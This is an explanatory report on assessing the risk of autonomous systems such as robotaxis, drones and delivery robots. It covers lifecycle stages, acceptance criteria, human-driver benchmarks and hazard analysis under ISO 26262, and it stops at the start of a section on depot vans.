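# Risk assessment for autonomous systems, from first concept to updates after release

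## What is an autonomous system, and what does assessing its risk involve?

Risk assessment for autonomous systems means working out how a machine or program that acts without step-by-step human direction could cause harm, how likely and serious that harm would be, and what to do about it. Makers begin before they expose anyone to the system and repeat the assessment for as long as it stays in use. Most of the vocabulary comes from older safety engineering for machinery, aircraft and cars, and it still mostly applies, although some of its underlying assumptions apply less well to autonomous systems.

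*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) defines autonomous systems as those that can take decisions "free from direct human control". Autonomy often covers only part of a job. For example, an office robot described in the guidance delivers small packages by itself but relies on a person to load them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes how these systems work as a loop of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Sensors capture data, perception software turns it into objects and concepts, planning software predicts what may happen next and picks an action, and low-level controllers carry out that action.

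The driverless taxi is the most familiar autonomous system. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that leads the American market, runs roughly 4,000 of them, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). The car moves at traffic speed among people who never agreed to take part, and it can usually reach a safe state by stopping.

An inspection drone that photographs a bridge for cracks works in a quieter setting, and its operator can often keep people away. But it cannot just stop, because it needs somewhere to land. By contrast, *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a ground robot that patrols a nuclear store, slows down when radiation passes one threshold, and halts to await retrieval when it passes a higher one.

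A software agent is a program, typically built on a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks by reading files, sending email or spending money through its user's accounts. It has no body, and any damage it does comes through the permissions people give it. Thousands of copies can make the same mistake on the same day.

### Harm, hazard and risk

The standard definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for people who write safety standards. *Harm* is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. In the analysis of whole systems, it usually means a system state that can lead to harm in some circumstances. *Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often that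 exposure leads to a dangerous event, and how well they can avoid or limit the harm. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all protective measures are in place.

The office delivery robot shows how the terms connect. The harm is an injured colleague. The hazard is the robot approaching a blind corner too fast to stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot rounds the corner 100 times a day, meets someone on one pass in twenty, fails to stop in one meeting in a thousand, and that the person fails to step aside in one of those cases in ten. Then

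100 × 1/20 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 0.0005 collisions a day,

or one every five and a half years. Severity is a separate matter: a light robot at walking pace leaves a bruise, while a heavily loaded one could break an elderly visitor's hip. Now the makers program the robot to slow down at corners, and it fails to stop in only one meeting in 10,000. One collision every 55 years is the residual risk for one robot. For a fleet of 100 in similar offices, it is one collision every 200 days.

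These figures hold only under the conditions that the makers had in mind. Engineers call those conditions the *operational design domain*, or ODD. For road vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lists limits of geography, environment and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Vague limits are dangerous. Hawkins and colleagues point out that an ODD containing merely "doors" misses the difference between wood and glass, and a laser scanner may not detect a glass door. Nobody then assesses what the robot does in front of one. (They use the broader name "operational domain model" for systems of every kind.)

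### The cycle of assessment

Risk assessment is a repeating cycle. The risk management vocabulary in ISO (2009) has separate terms for identification, analysis, evaluation, treatment and monitoring. The team first identifies what could go wrong, and for whom, then analyses the risk by estimating probability and severity. In evaluation, it compares the estimate with the level of risk that the makers, or society, will tolerate. In treatment, it changes something to reduce the risk. The team then repeats the process because the system has changed since it was analysed. ISO/IEC strictly limit the term "risk assessment" to analysis and evaluation, and count identification as part of analysis, but in everyday use the term covers the whole cycle.

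Identification has to include *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which is use that the supplier did not intend but that can be predicted from ordinary human behaviour. For example, an employee will eventually stack boxes in front of the delivery robot's sensor. Identification also has to cover installation, maintenance, repair and disposal, when the people at risk may be technicians instead of users.

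ISO/IEC rank the treatments. Designers should first remove the hazard or reduce the risk through the design itself, for example by making a robot too light and slow to hurt anyone. Guards and protective devices come next, such as a bumper that cuts the motor. Warnings and instructions come last. The treatments are ranked this way because a light robot stays light, while a bumper can break and people ignore warnings.

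Repeating the assessment matters because a treatment for one risk can create a new hazard. Many driverless cars stop when they meet a situation they cannot handle, which lowers the chance of a crash. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes the consequences in San Francisco, where emergency responders reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, a count the fire department later raised to 74. Nobody definitively showed that a resulting delay had injured anyone, but a team that looked only at collisions would have counted those stops as successes and missed the interference.

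### The stages of a product's life

The loop is repeated at every stage of a product's life, with different information each time. The European regulation divides the life of an automated driving system into design, development, production, field operation, service and decommissioning. This report uses similar stages but gives the decision to release and later changes their own stages, because each needs its own judgement.

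| Stage | What the makers know | What is still cheap to alter | Question for the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | The purpose, the likely users, a rough idea of the setting | Nearly everything: the task, the place, the top speed, whether to build it | What harms are possible, and can a design keep them tolerable? |
| Design | The architecture, the sensors, the planned behaviour | Components, layout, what the system does when it cannot continue | What must the design do to prevent or limit each hazard? |
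| Testing | How the built system behaves in the trials so far | Software, settings and the limits of the ODD; rarely hardware | Does the system meet its safety requirements, and what did the analysis miss? |
| Release | The test results and the gaps in them | Where, when and in what numbers to start | Is the residual risk acceptable for this version, place and use? |
| Operation | Incidents, near misses, real conditions of use | Service area, speed limits, staff procedures | Do the assumptions behind the release still hold? |
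| Change | Much about the old version, little about the new one | The change itself, until it reaches the fleet | Which earlier conclusions does the change undo? |
| Retirement | The service record and the state of ageing units | The timing and method of withdrawal | Who could come to harm during or after shutdown? |

Retired systems can still pose risks that are easy to forget. An old drone's battery can catch fire, and an abandoned software agent may still have working passwords.

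Researchers disagree about how steeply the cost of a correction rises from stage to stage. Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues (2004) estimated the increase for NASA in *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle*, using projects that resemble a large spacecraft, a military aircraft or a small communications satellite. They estimated that a mistaken requirement that costs 1 unit to fix if found while the team is writing requirements would cost 3–8 units if found during design, 7–16 during manufacture, 21–78 during integration and testing, and 29 to more than 1,500 once the system is operating.

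*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) reports no such pattern in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Late fixes did not consistently or substantially take more effort than early ones. All 171 projects used the same development method, which came from the employer of two of the researchers, so they may have been more orderly than most. The two findings are compatible, and both are relevant to autonomous systems, which combine hardware and software. Moving a sensor after building 4,000 cars resembles the problems in the NASA study, while changing a braking threshold is closer to the projects that Menzies and colleagues studied. Neither study counts the injuries that an error causes before anyone finds it. Preventing those injuries is at least as important a reason for early assessment as saving engineering hours.

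### Four features that strain older methods

Conventional safety engineering relies heavily on a person who can step in. ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for malfunctions, grades each hazard partly by *controllability*, meaning how readily the people involved, usually the driver, could still avoid the harm. Koopman and Widen call this rating potentially problematic for a car with no driver. Drivers also do things that were never listed as safety functions, such as deciding not to set out in a storm. In one crash that Koopman and Widen recount, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which braked, hit the person and stopped. Its software then lost track of the pedestrian, and the car pulled over with the person underneath. A human driver would very probably have got out to look. Remote staff can only partly replace a driver. Under the European regulation,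 a remote operator may ask the system to stop or confirm a manoeuvre that it proposes while stationary, but may not drive the vehicle. Steering and emergency braking also happen within milliseconds, too fast for a remote operator to control.

Risk is also harder to assess in some settings than in others. Engineers can go through the short list of situations that a caged factory robot will meet, but they can't list everything that could happen on a street. Hodge and colleagues describe the usual *closed-world assumption* that the data a system meets in use will come from the same statistical distribution as its training and test data. Public roads break that assumption, and the worst problem is what Koopman and Widen call a heavy tail, a very large number of hazards that are each very rare. If 1,000 different hazards each occur once in 100 million miles, then together they occur once in 100,000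 miles. A million miles of testing would reveal about ten of them, and fixing all ten would lower the total risk by about 1% if the hazards are equally serious.

Much of the behaviour also comes from data instead of written rules. Engineers can read a hand-written rule and trace it to a requirement, but they cannot do this with the millions of numerical weights in a trained network. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. It may fail on a Chinese sign, which lies outside the ODD, or on a rare European sign that appeared in only a few training images. It may also fail on a European sign that the training data did contain, because the network did not learn that sign under the settings that gave the best overall score. A check on the car's location would warn of the first failure but not the other two.

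Finally, the product keeps changing after sale. Koopman and Widen write that the car industry has traditionally presumed a vehicle to be safe when it enters series production, and has treated any defect that emerges later as the result of a mistake in development or manufacture. They expect autonomous vehicles to need updates throughout their lives, because roads change and because some gaps in the requirements will remain however thorough the preparation. A safety argument that was sound for last year's software may therefore not apply to the car after an update.

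The older methods are still useful. Koopman and Widen want new definitions of safety but accept that existing techniques for finding and analysing hazards still apply. Hawkins and colleagues likewise present their York guidance as an addition to an ordinary system-safety process. Koopman and Widen also concede that human drivers make all the kinds of mistakes they list. The difficulty is in showing beforehand how often an automated system will make them.

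### Why "pre-deployment" is not one moment

Suppose the delivery robot moves from its office to a hospital, where patients on crutches fail to step aside in half of the dangerous meetings instead of a tenth. Collisions become five times as frequent, even though the robot's code is unchanged. The earlier assessment was correct only for the office.

Each new place, use or version amounts to a new deployment, so the developer repeats the work that comes before deployment. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) commits the company to repeating the analysis behind its first driverless service before it releases safety-relevant software updates, enters brand new areas or introduces new vehicle platforms. Quartz (2026) reported that when Waymo began driving a new model, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, it had a specialist on board at first. Changes also bring new paperwork. After California's Department of Motor Vehicles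 approved a wider ODD for Waymo in November 2025, Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* asked a second state regulator to approve an updated passenger safety plan to go with it.

These occasions now come quickly. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an expansion across five markets within about a week. Nobody could repeat a full assessment from scratch at that pace. Waymo (2025) instead compares its driving in each new city with a proven baseline, looks for local peculiarities and adjusts the software where necessary. It reports that the peculiarities are "becoming fewer with every city", which is plausible, since a junction in Nashville has a lot in common with one in Orlando. But this method depends on noticing which differences matter, and some that have mattered were not differences between cities.

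In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because their software could fail to recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). Cars had driven into closed zones in San Francisco and Phoenix. *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, an entry in The Machine Record, an online incident registry, reports that California later barred the company's robotaxis from state freeways after further incidents near Burlingame, and that Waymo filed a recall over closed freeway lanes while still developing a remedy. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem.

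A repair creates a new version of the system, which needs its own assessment. After Waymo robotaxis passed stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin, the company installed corrective software, finishing on 17 November 2025. A year later, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents had happened after the installation was complete. That doesn't prove the repair failed, because a growing fleet encounters more buses and an open investigation attracts more reports. To determine whether it worked, investigators would need to compare the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus before and after the update.

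## Which harms count, and how much risk is acceptable?

Counting the school buses that robotaxis passed before and after an update shows whether the update helped, but to judge whether the cars are now safe enough, somebody must also decide how many such passes are tolerable. Engineers state this decision as an *acceptance criterion*, a condition that the remaining risk must meet.

Makers should write down their criterion for acceptable risk before they see any results, because a large set of results will nearly always contain some comparison that makes the system look safe. Suppose a driverless car is exactly as safe as a human driver, and any one comparison has a one in twenty chance of wrongly showing that it is safer. A team that makes ten independent comparisons and publishes the best one has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of reporting that the car is safer. Real comparisons overlap, so the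 true chance is lower, but it is still above 5%. Once the company has built the cars and announced a launch date, it has a financial reason to choose a criterion that the cars meet. Setting the criterion early also helps the team plan its tests, because checking a limit of one serious injury in 10 million miles takes far more driving than checking a limit of one in 100,000. The makers can still revise the criterion later, provided they record why and apply the new version to fresh data.

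### The main rules

Older industries have several rules for deciding how much risk is acceptable. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) lists many of them and treats "safe enough" as an argument and not just a number. To compare the rules on a single case, suppose a driverless taxi service wants to drive 100 million miles a year in a city of 500,000 people, and its makers predict ten serious injuries and one death a year. (These figures are invented.) According to *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), analysts make such a prediction by multiplying the car's exposure to each scenario in the operational design domain by the probability of a crash and the severity of the consequences, then adding up the products.

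Under the rule *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), the makers keep reducing the risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose a better system for cleaning the cameras costs £500,000 a year and prevents two of the ten injuries, while extra laser scanners cost £60 million a year and prevent one more. If society normally spends up to £300,000 to prevent a serious injury, the makers must buy the cleaning system but may refuse the scanners, which leaves eight injuries. The rule itself sets no maximum risk, so a very dangerous machine could pass if every improvement were expensive enough. It also works only if makers can estimate how much risk there is to reduce. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) credits ISO 26262 with a way to do this for component faults, but leaves to future research the risk from cars whose parts all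 work as designed.

The French rule *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing one. If the city's taxi drivers seriously injure seven people over a given distance, a driverless service that seriously injures eight over the same distance fails. The same service would pass in a city where taxi drivers seriously injure eight or more.

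A *positive risk balance* means fewer injuries and deaths than human driving would cause. If the city's drivers in general would seriously injure twelve people over those 100 million miles, the service that just failed the comparison with professional drivers passes this one, because it causes a third fewer serious injuries. A German government ethics commission proposed this criterion in 2017 alongside other restrictions, but Koopman and Widen observe that the car industry typically singles it out.

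A *fixed numerical limit* doesn't depend on how well anyone drives. One version, called minimum endogenous mortality, takes the lowest death rate of any age group and lets a new technology add only a small fraction of that rate. Suppose the rate is 2 in 10,000 a year and the permitted addition is a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000. Whether a system meets the limit depends heavily on whom the analyst counts as exposed. One death a year among 500,000 residents is well within the limit, but if half of that risk falls on the 10,000 people who live along the busiest route, each of them faces a risk of 1 in 20,000, five times the limit.

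*Absence of unreasonable risk* is the most common standard for road vehicles and the least specific. ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", and gives no number. Koopman and Widen report that carmakers usually check that no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk, and that the standard doesn't explicitly require them to add up the risks. If the taxi company found 400 hazards and accepted each one at 0.05 serious injuries a year, it would have accepted 20 serious injuries a year, far more than the human drivers cause. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, instead applies to the vehicle's overall risk and strongly recommends adding up the risks from individual hazards.

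### Which human, which roads, which crashes?

Regulators usually explain "unreasonable" by comparison with a *competent and careful* human driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for at least that level. The phrase comes from ordinary traffic law, where it is the legal benchmark for whether a person is driving safely, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026). For engineers, *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) interprets "careful" as noticing risks in time and "competent" as driving well, especially in critical situations. A car modelled on an overly careful driver would make very little progress on the road.

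This driver is better than average, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. According to the government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), Britain's law reform bodies had also considered a much stricter standard, a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, and a looser one, the average driver. The people they consulted agreed only that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general.

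The comparison also depends on which roads and which crashes are counted. In the invented figures below, an automated car drives only on city streets and has 0.8 injury crashes per million miles, including 0.04 serious ones.

| Human drivers in the comparison | Crashes counted | Human rate per million miles | Automated car's rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers, all roads in the country | Any injury | 0.6 | 0.8 | Worse |
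| All drivers, same city streets | Any injury | 1.2 | 0.8 | Better |
| Sober, attentive drivers, same streets | Any injury | 0.7 | 0.8 | Worse |
| Sober, attentive drivers, same streets | Serious injury | 0.06 | 0.04 | Better |

The car is the same in every row. The national average makes human drivers look safer because it includes motorways, which have few crashes per mile. Incomplete records can also change the result. If the police don't know about 40% of human injury crashes, while the company logs all of its own, the attentive drivers' true rate is about 1.2 and the third row also becomes "better".

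The British draft limits comparisons to similar places and circumstances, and to drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, which rules out the first two rows. It doesn't set a numerical target. The government argues that early deployments will be too small for statistically significant results, that local crash records are unreliable, and that nobody can know the crash rate at the moment of authorisation. It proposes to assess behaviour instead, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority takes a similar approach, and defines the careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. The advantage of assessing behaviour is that examiners can observe it before release. But this approach assumes that good behaviour leads to fewer crashes, and an automated car may drive well for months and still fail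 in ways that no examiner has seen in a human driver.

UN Regulation 157, an international rule for automated driving, expresses the benchmark as computer models. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's research centre, describes two models that separate preventable crashes, which the car must avoid, from unpreventable ones in three kinds of motorway event. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, note that both models represent a "competent and careful" driver. If one model avoids a crash and the other doesn't, whether the car must avoid it depends on which model the assessor uses.

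Meeting the benchmark may not satisfy the public. In a survey reported in DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, 36.8% of respondents were willing to use a vehicle as safe as a competent and careful driver, and 56.5% were willing to use one that was slightly safer. The share reached three in four only for a much safer vehicle. The survey asked about riding in the car, and a pedestrian who gets no benefit from it might demand more. The British government still proposes matching a competent and careful driver as the minimum. It argues that a higher standard has no agreed definition and would delay vehicles that could already reduce injuries.

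### What the driving rules leave undefined

*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the UN, EU, German and British rules it examined explicitly defines safety or risk. UN Regulation 157 and the EU regulation define only "unreasonable" risk, as a level "increased compared to a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Both allow for some remaining risk, and Nolte and colleagues consider them clear enough on that point for engineers to work with.

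The UN and EU texts do not clearly define which harms count. The UN text gives few hints, so a manufacturer could compare its car with a human driver on crashes, traffic violations or even disruption to traffic flow. The EU text implies that risk means danger of death or injury, and it gives priority to protecting human life. Unlike the UN text, it also ties the acceptance criteria to the system's own operating conditions. A manufacturer could therefore read the UN benchmark as covering roads its car will never use.

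German law sets different standards for acceptable risk in different provisions. One requires the authorities to withdraw a permit if hazards to life and limb "cannot be ruled out", which would technically prohibit any car on any road. Another allows risk up to the level typical of local traffic, and a third requires evidence that the automated vehicle is safer than human-driven ones. Nolte and colleagues prefer the British Act, which refers to an "acceptably safe standard" and, by their reading, covers traffic violations and public inconvenience as well as injury. They say it was too early for a firm verdict because the detailed British rules didn't yet exist.

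The omissions matter because safety and mobility conflict, as when stopped robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews in San Francisco. Without a list of harms, a developer can't tell whether a blocked street counts as a harm under the law.

### When a good average hides a bad pattern

Koopman and Widen object to any rule that judges safety only by total deaths. They imagine a technology that halves road deaths but doubles deaths among pedestrians. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people die each year, 20 of them pedestrians, and that the technology cuts the total to 50 but raises pedestrian deaths to 40. Car occupants would be safer, but more people who never chose the technology would die. Koopman and Widen make the same point about emergency crews at the roadside, who could be at greater risk even as total deaths fell.

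A company can also be negligent even if its system improves safety on average. One company programmed its driving automation to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph and had to recall it. Koopman and Widen suppose, for argument's sake, that rolling stops reduce rear-end collisions and improve safety overall. The company would still have automated a traffic offence, and a court could find it negligent if a car rolled through a stop sign and hit a pedestrian it hadn't detected. US regulators already work partly this way. They look for specific defects behind a pattern of losses, and historically have not weighed a vehicle's overall balance of risk.

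Koopman and Widen therefore redefine safety as meeting a set of *safety constraints*, limits that stakeholders place on risk or other aspects of the system. A positive risk balance can be one constraint. Others might cap the risk to a particular group or forbid certain behaviour whatever its average effect. They define risk to include patterns of losses as well as single events, both weighted by their importance to the people affected.

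The best reply is that constraints can lead to more deaths. In the example, rejecting the technology would save 20 pedestrians a year, but 70 other people would die, and their deaths count just as much. Koopman and Widen concede that some constraints might reduce net safety. The reply is a strong argument against an absolute veto, but makers rarely have to choose between the flawed system and no system. They can slow the cars near crossings and keep most of the benefit, and a constraint gives them a reason to do so. The reply also doesn't justify publishing only the total. The British draft takes a middle position, under which automated vehicles should improve safety for everyone and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", but it doesn't define "disproportionate".

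Checking each group separately takes more data than checking the average. If pedestrians suffer a fifth of the injuries, a company needs five times as many miles to observe 100 pedestrian injuries as to observe 100 injuries of all kinds. It may therefore learn that the average is good long before it can tell who is worse off.

Nolte and colleagues argue more narrowly that existing definitions of risk already cover wider harms if "harm" includes the violation of things people value, such as mobility or obedience to the law, so the new term "loss" mostly moves the complexity elsewhere. Koopman and Widen had anticipated the suggestion that existing terms could be read more broadly, and they answer that companies aiming only at compliance will choose whichever reading costs them least. That is a good reason for the standard to name the wider harms, whichever term it uses.

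### Ethical and psychological hazards

The British standard BS 8611 is a guide to the *ethical hazards* of robots for designers, managers and others. BSI's *Robots and robotic devices. Ethical design and application of robots* (2023) describes these as broader than physical hazards because they include psychological and social ones. The current edition, from March 2023, revises the material that helps users identify ethical risks. The 2016 edition, according to *RoboTed* (2020), listed 20 hazards and risks in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental.

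Ethical hazards belong in the same assessment as physical ones, and assessors should consider them early. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), a white paper on robots in hazardous environments, warns that ethical hazards become "baked in" if designers miss them. Its example is hidden bias in training data, which becomes part of how the finished system makes decisions.

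Teams can search for ethical hazards much as they search for physical ones. In *EHAZOP* (2024), participants applied the prompt word MORE to the social function of an assistive robot called Ari, and considered what might happen if the robot exceeded its user's expectations. They found seven hazards, including "robot addiction", in which a user comes to prefer the robot's company to that of people who seem less concerned. Most participants thought that a team could have found four of the seven without the method but would probably have missed the other three. A fairer test than the participants' opinion would be to have a second group assess the same robot without the prompts.

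A car can cause psychological harm even when it does nothing physically wrong. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) describes a car turning into a narrow street as a dog pulls a pedestrian out from between parked cars. The pedestrian and the dog stop in time, and the car could steer around them, but it brakes violently instead. Nobody is hurt, but the passenger is frightened and worries that the next car will hit them from behind. The framework divides psychological safety into trust, perceived control, predictability and perceived support, and grades the possible losses from S1 to S3, with surprise at S1 and shock at S3.

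The grades are provisional. The framework grades fear or anxiety as S3 when it accompanies a loss of perceived safety but S2 when it comes from unpredictable behaviour, and its only demonstration is this one constructed scenario. It could still help a design team notice that the car should explain an emergency stop to its passenger, but the team can't yet use it to decide how many frightened passengers are acceptable, or how much fear to accept in exchange for a lower chance of hitting the dog.

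### Who sets the criteria

In the EU, the manufacturer decides how much risk is acceptable. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) quotes the rule that the manufacturer "shall define the acceptance criteria" and derive its validation targets from them. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without any fault, also requires criteria but does not specify what they should be, and UL 4600 lets whoever writes the safety case decide what "safe" means. A draft of UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, written for the UN's vehicle rules, asks manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply the benchmark of a competent and careful driver, and does not presume that any one approach is better. Waymo, for example, has twelve criteria of its own.

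There are good reasons to let developers choose their own criterion. The developer knows the system best, and one number is unlikely to suit both a motorway lorry and a robot in a hospital corridor. But the developer also benefits from a lenient criterion and can choose whichever row of the table above makes its system look best. Two companies may both claim that their cars are safer than human drivers but compare them with different groups of drivers, so outsiders can't tell which car is safer. Salem and colleagues think the criteria should be negotiated across society, since most of the people at risk are neither customers nor shareholders.

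Publishing the criterion and its human baseline before testing would prevent the worst abuses. The regulator also needs the power to reject a criterion as too weak, because otherwise it can only check whether the company has met a standard the company chose itself. Britain makes the minister responsible for the overall standard, but the draft contains no numerical target, so a developer that wants to present crash statistics must still decide which crashes to count and how large an improvement to call a success.

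## How are hazards identified and ranked when the system is only a concept?

Developers need a list of hazards before they can apply an acceptance criterion. At the concept stage, they have to draw up that list from a written description of the system, then rank it so that the worst hazards get the most engineering effort.

### The operating context comes first

Hawkins and colleagues start by writing down what the system will do by itself, the conditions it will work in, and the scenarios, or sequences of events, it is likely to meet. If they leave out a scenario, they cannot assess it or design protection against it, so they try to miss as few as possible, for example by checking their scenarios against data from systems already in service.

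The right level of detail is hard to judge. For a driverless shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, Hawkins and colleagues list children and adults separately because they differ in ways that affect safety. But more detail means more combinations to examine. Three features of the setting with four possible values each give 64 combinations, and five give 1,024. The list also has to include people who have no part in the system's task, such as a visitor wandering through the office where the delivery robot works.

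Next, the team examines the system's decisions. If there is a box in the robot's path, the robot can carry on, slow down, steer round it or stop. Hawkins and colleagues work through these options twice, once assuming the robot has detected the box and once assuming it hasn't. Carrying on leads to a collision either way, while stopping prevents the collision but may block the corridor. False detections can also be hazardous. A driverless car that detects a cyclist who isn't there may stop at a roundabout, and the car behind may hit it.

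### Guide words

Teams often use *guide-word analysis*, also called a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), to find out how the system itself could go wrong. They list the system's functions and ask what would happen if each one were lost, excessive, insufficient or intermittent. They ask the same questions about every function so that they consider failures they wouldn't otherwise have thought of.

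A study of automated lane centring for NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, gives an idea of how much work this takes. One of the system's functions calculates how much steering the car needs to return to its path. If the function is lost, the car drifts out of its lane. If it calculates too much steering, the car overshoots, and if it calculates too little, the car runs wide on a bend. The analysts applied seven guide words to 24 functions and recorded 153 malfunctions, 113 of which could create a hazard. All 113 came down to just five hazards for the whole vehicle, such as leaving the lane because the system steers too much. (STPA, a method covered in the next section, produced the same five and a sixth that the analysts merged with one of them.)

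The method also works for other machines. Tiusanen (2014), in *An approach for the assessment of safety risks*, applied it to automated ore transport in mines and to container handling, and the companies involved adopted it.

A malfunction is dangerous only in some situations, so the team has to consider malfunctions and situations together. In *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues (2018) systematically combined the functions and malfunctions of a driverless lorry with a structured set of road scenes. The lorry shields roadworks on the hard shoulder of German motorways. This method produces a long list of combinations automatically, but people still have to judge each one.

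### From hazard to integrity level

ISO 26262 uses a *hazard analysis and risk assessment*, or HARA, to turn such a list into a ranking. The team first defines the *item*, the system under analysis, and identifies its malfunctions and hazards. It then pairs each hazard with an operating situation to form a *hazardous event*. For example, the hazard "loss of braking" can be paired with the approach to a busy crossing.

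The team rates each event for severity, exposure and controllability. According to *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020), it does so without counting the item's internal safety mechanisms, because the rating determines how much protection the item needs.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Almost never | Controllable in general |
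| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of people could avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year for most drivers | At least 90% could avoid it |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Once a month or more for an average driver | Fewer than 90% could avoid it |
| 4 | – | Almost every drive | – |

The standard combines the classes with a lookup table, but adding the three numbers gives the same answer, as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains. A total of 10 gives *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL) D, the most demanding level. A total of 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total, or a zero on any scale, gives no ASIL, and ordinary quality management (QM) is enough.

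The level determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check the parts that prevent the event. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives typical levels of D for an airbag that goes off by itself, B for failed brake lights and A for the loss of both rear lights. The team also writes a *safety goal* for each event, such as "prevent unintended acceleration", which has the same level as the event.

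Companies rarely publish these analyses, but *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) presents a complete one for the roadworks lorry. A person drives the lorry to the site, and two of the entries concern sudden braking on the way, at up to 90 km/h with traffic behind. In the first, a fault switches on an automatic mode and the lorry brakes at 4 m/s². The analysts rated this S2 for severity, E4 for exposure and C2 for controllability, which adds up to 8, or ASIL B. In the second, the brakes come on at full force, which worsens controllability to C3 and raises the level to ASIL C.

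The published assumptions allow a rough check of that difference. The driver behind the lorry follows at 35 metres, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s², so needs about 90 metres to stop from 90 km/h. A lorry braking at 4 m/s² stops in 78 metres, leaving more than 20 metres between the vehicles. They collide if the lorry brakes harder than about 5.7 m/s².

The analysis also changed the design. At first, the goal of keeping the lorry on the hard shoulder was at level D, which made heavy demands on the sensors, software and steering. Stolte and colleagues then added a separate goal, also at D, of limiting the steering angle. With that limit, a faulty lorry would drift into the traffic lane slowly enough for other drivers to react, so the original goal dropped to B. The team also gave up the idea of having the lorry use the right-hand lane to drive round obstacles, because it was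 too difficult for the project's resources.

### Controllability without a driver

When the roadworks lorry runs with nobody aboard, Stolte and colleagues rate controllability by how well the people around it could react. For example, they chose C1 for a failure to stop for someone standing on the hard shoulder, because the lorry moves so slowly that the person can easily step aside. They consider controllability generally very low for highly automated vehicles with passengers.

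Hazards get much higher ratings when the driver can't be relied on to help. *SaSeVAL* (2021) describes a car that drives itself into roadworks because it failed to warn the driver and hand back control. The event is rated S3, E3 and C3, which gives ASIL C. It gets C3 because the driver isn't supposed to be watching the road. With an attentive driver, it would get C1 and the level would drop to ASIL A. In the NHTSA study, hazards ranged from B to D when the driver was sure to be engaged, but all five were D when the driver might not be. These ratings are suitably cautious, but if every hazard is rated D, the levels no longer help the team to choose between them.

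*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures to fill the gap. *Transferability* is the vehicle's ability to switch to its fallback and reach a safe state in time, graded from T0 (seamless) to T3 (none). *Predictability* is how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do. The paper also compares the fallback grade claimed in the design with the grade that tests support in each setting, because a car designed to pull onto the hard shoulder can't do so if the shoulder is blocked.

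Both measures would be useful evidence, but a good fallback shouldn't lower the initial integrity level. The level is supposed to determine how reliable the fallback must be, so the reasoning is circular if a team assumes a reliable fallback when setting the level.

### The depot vans

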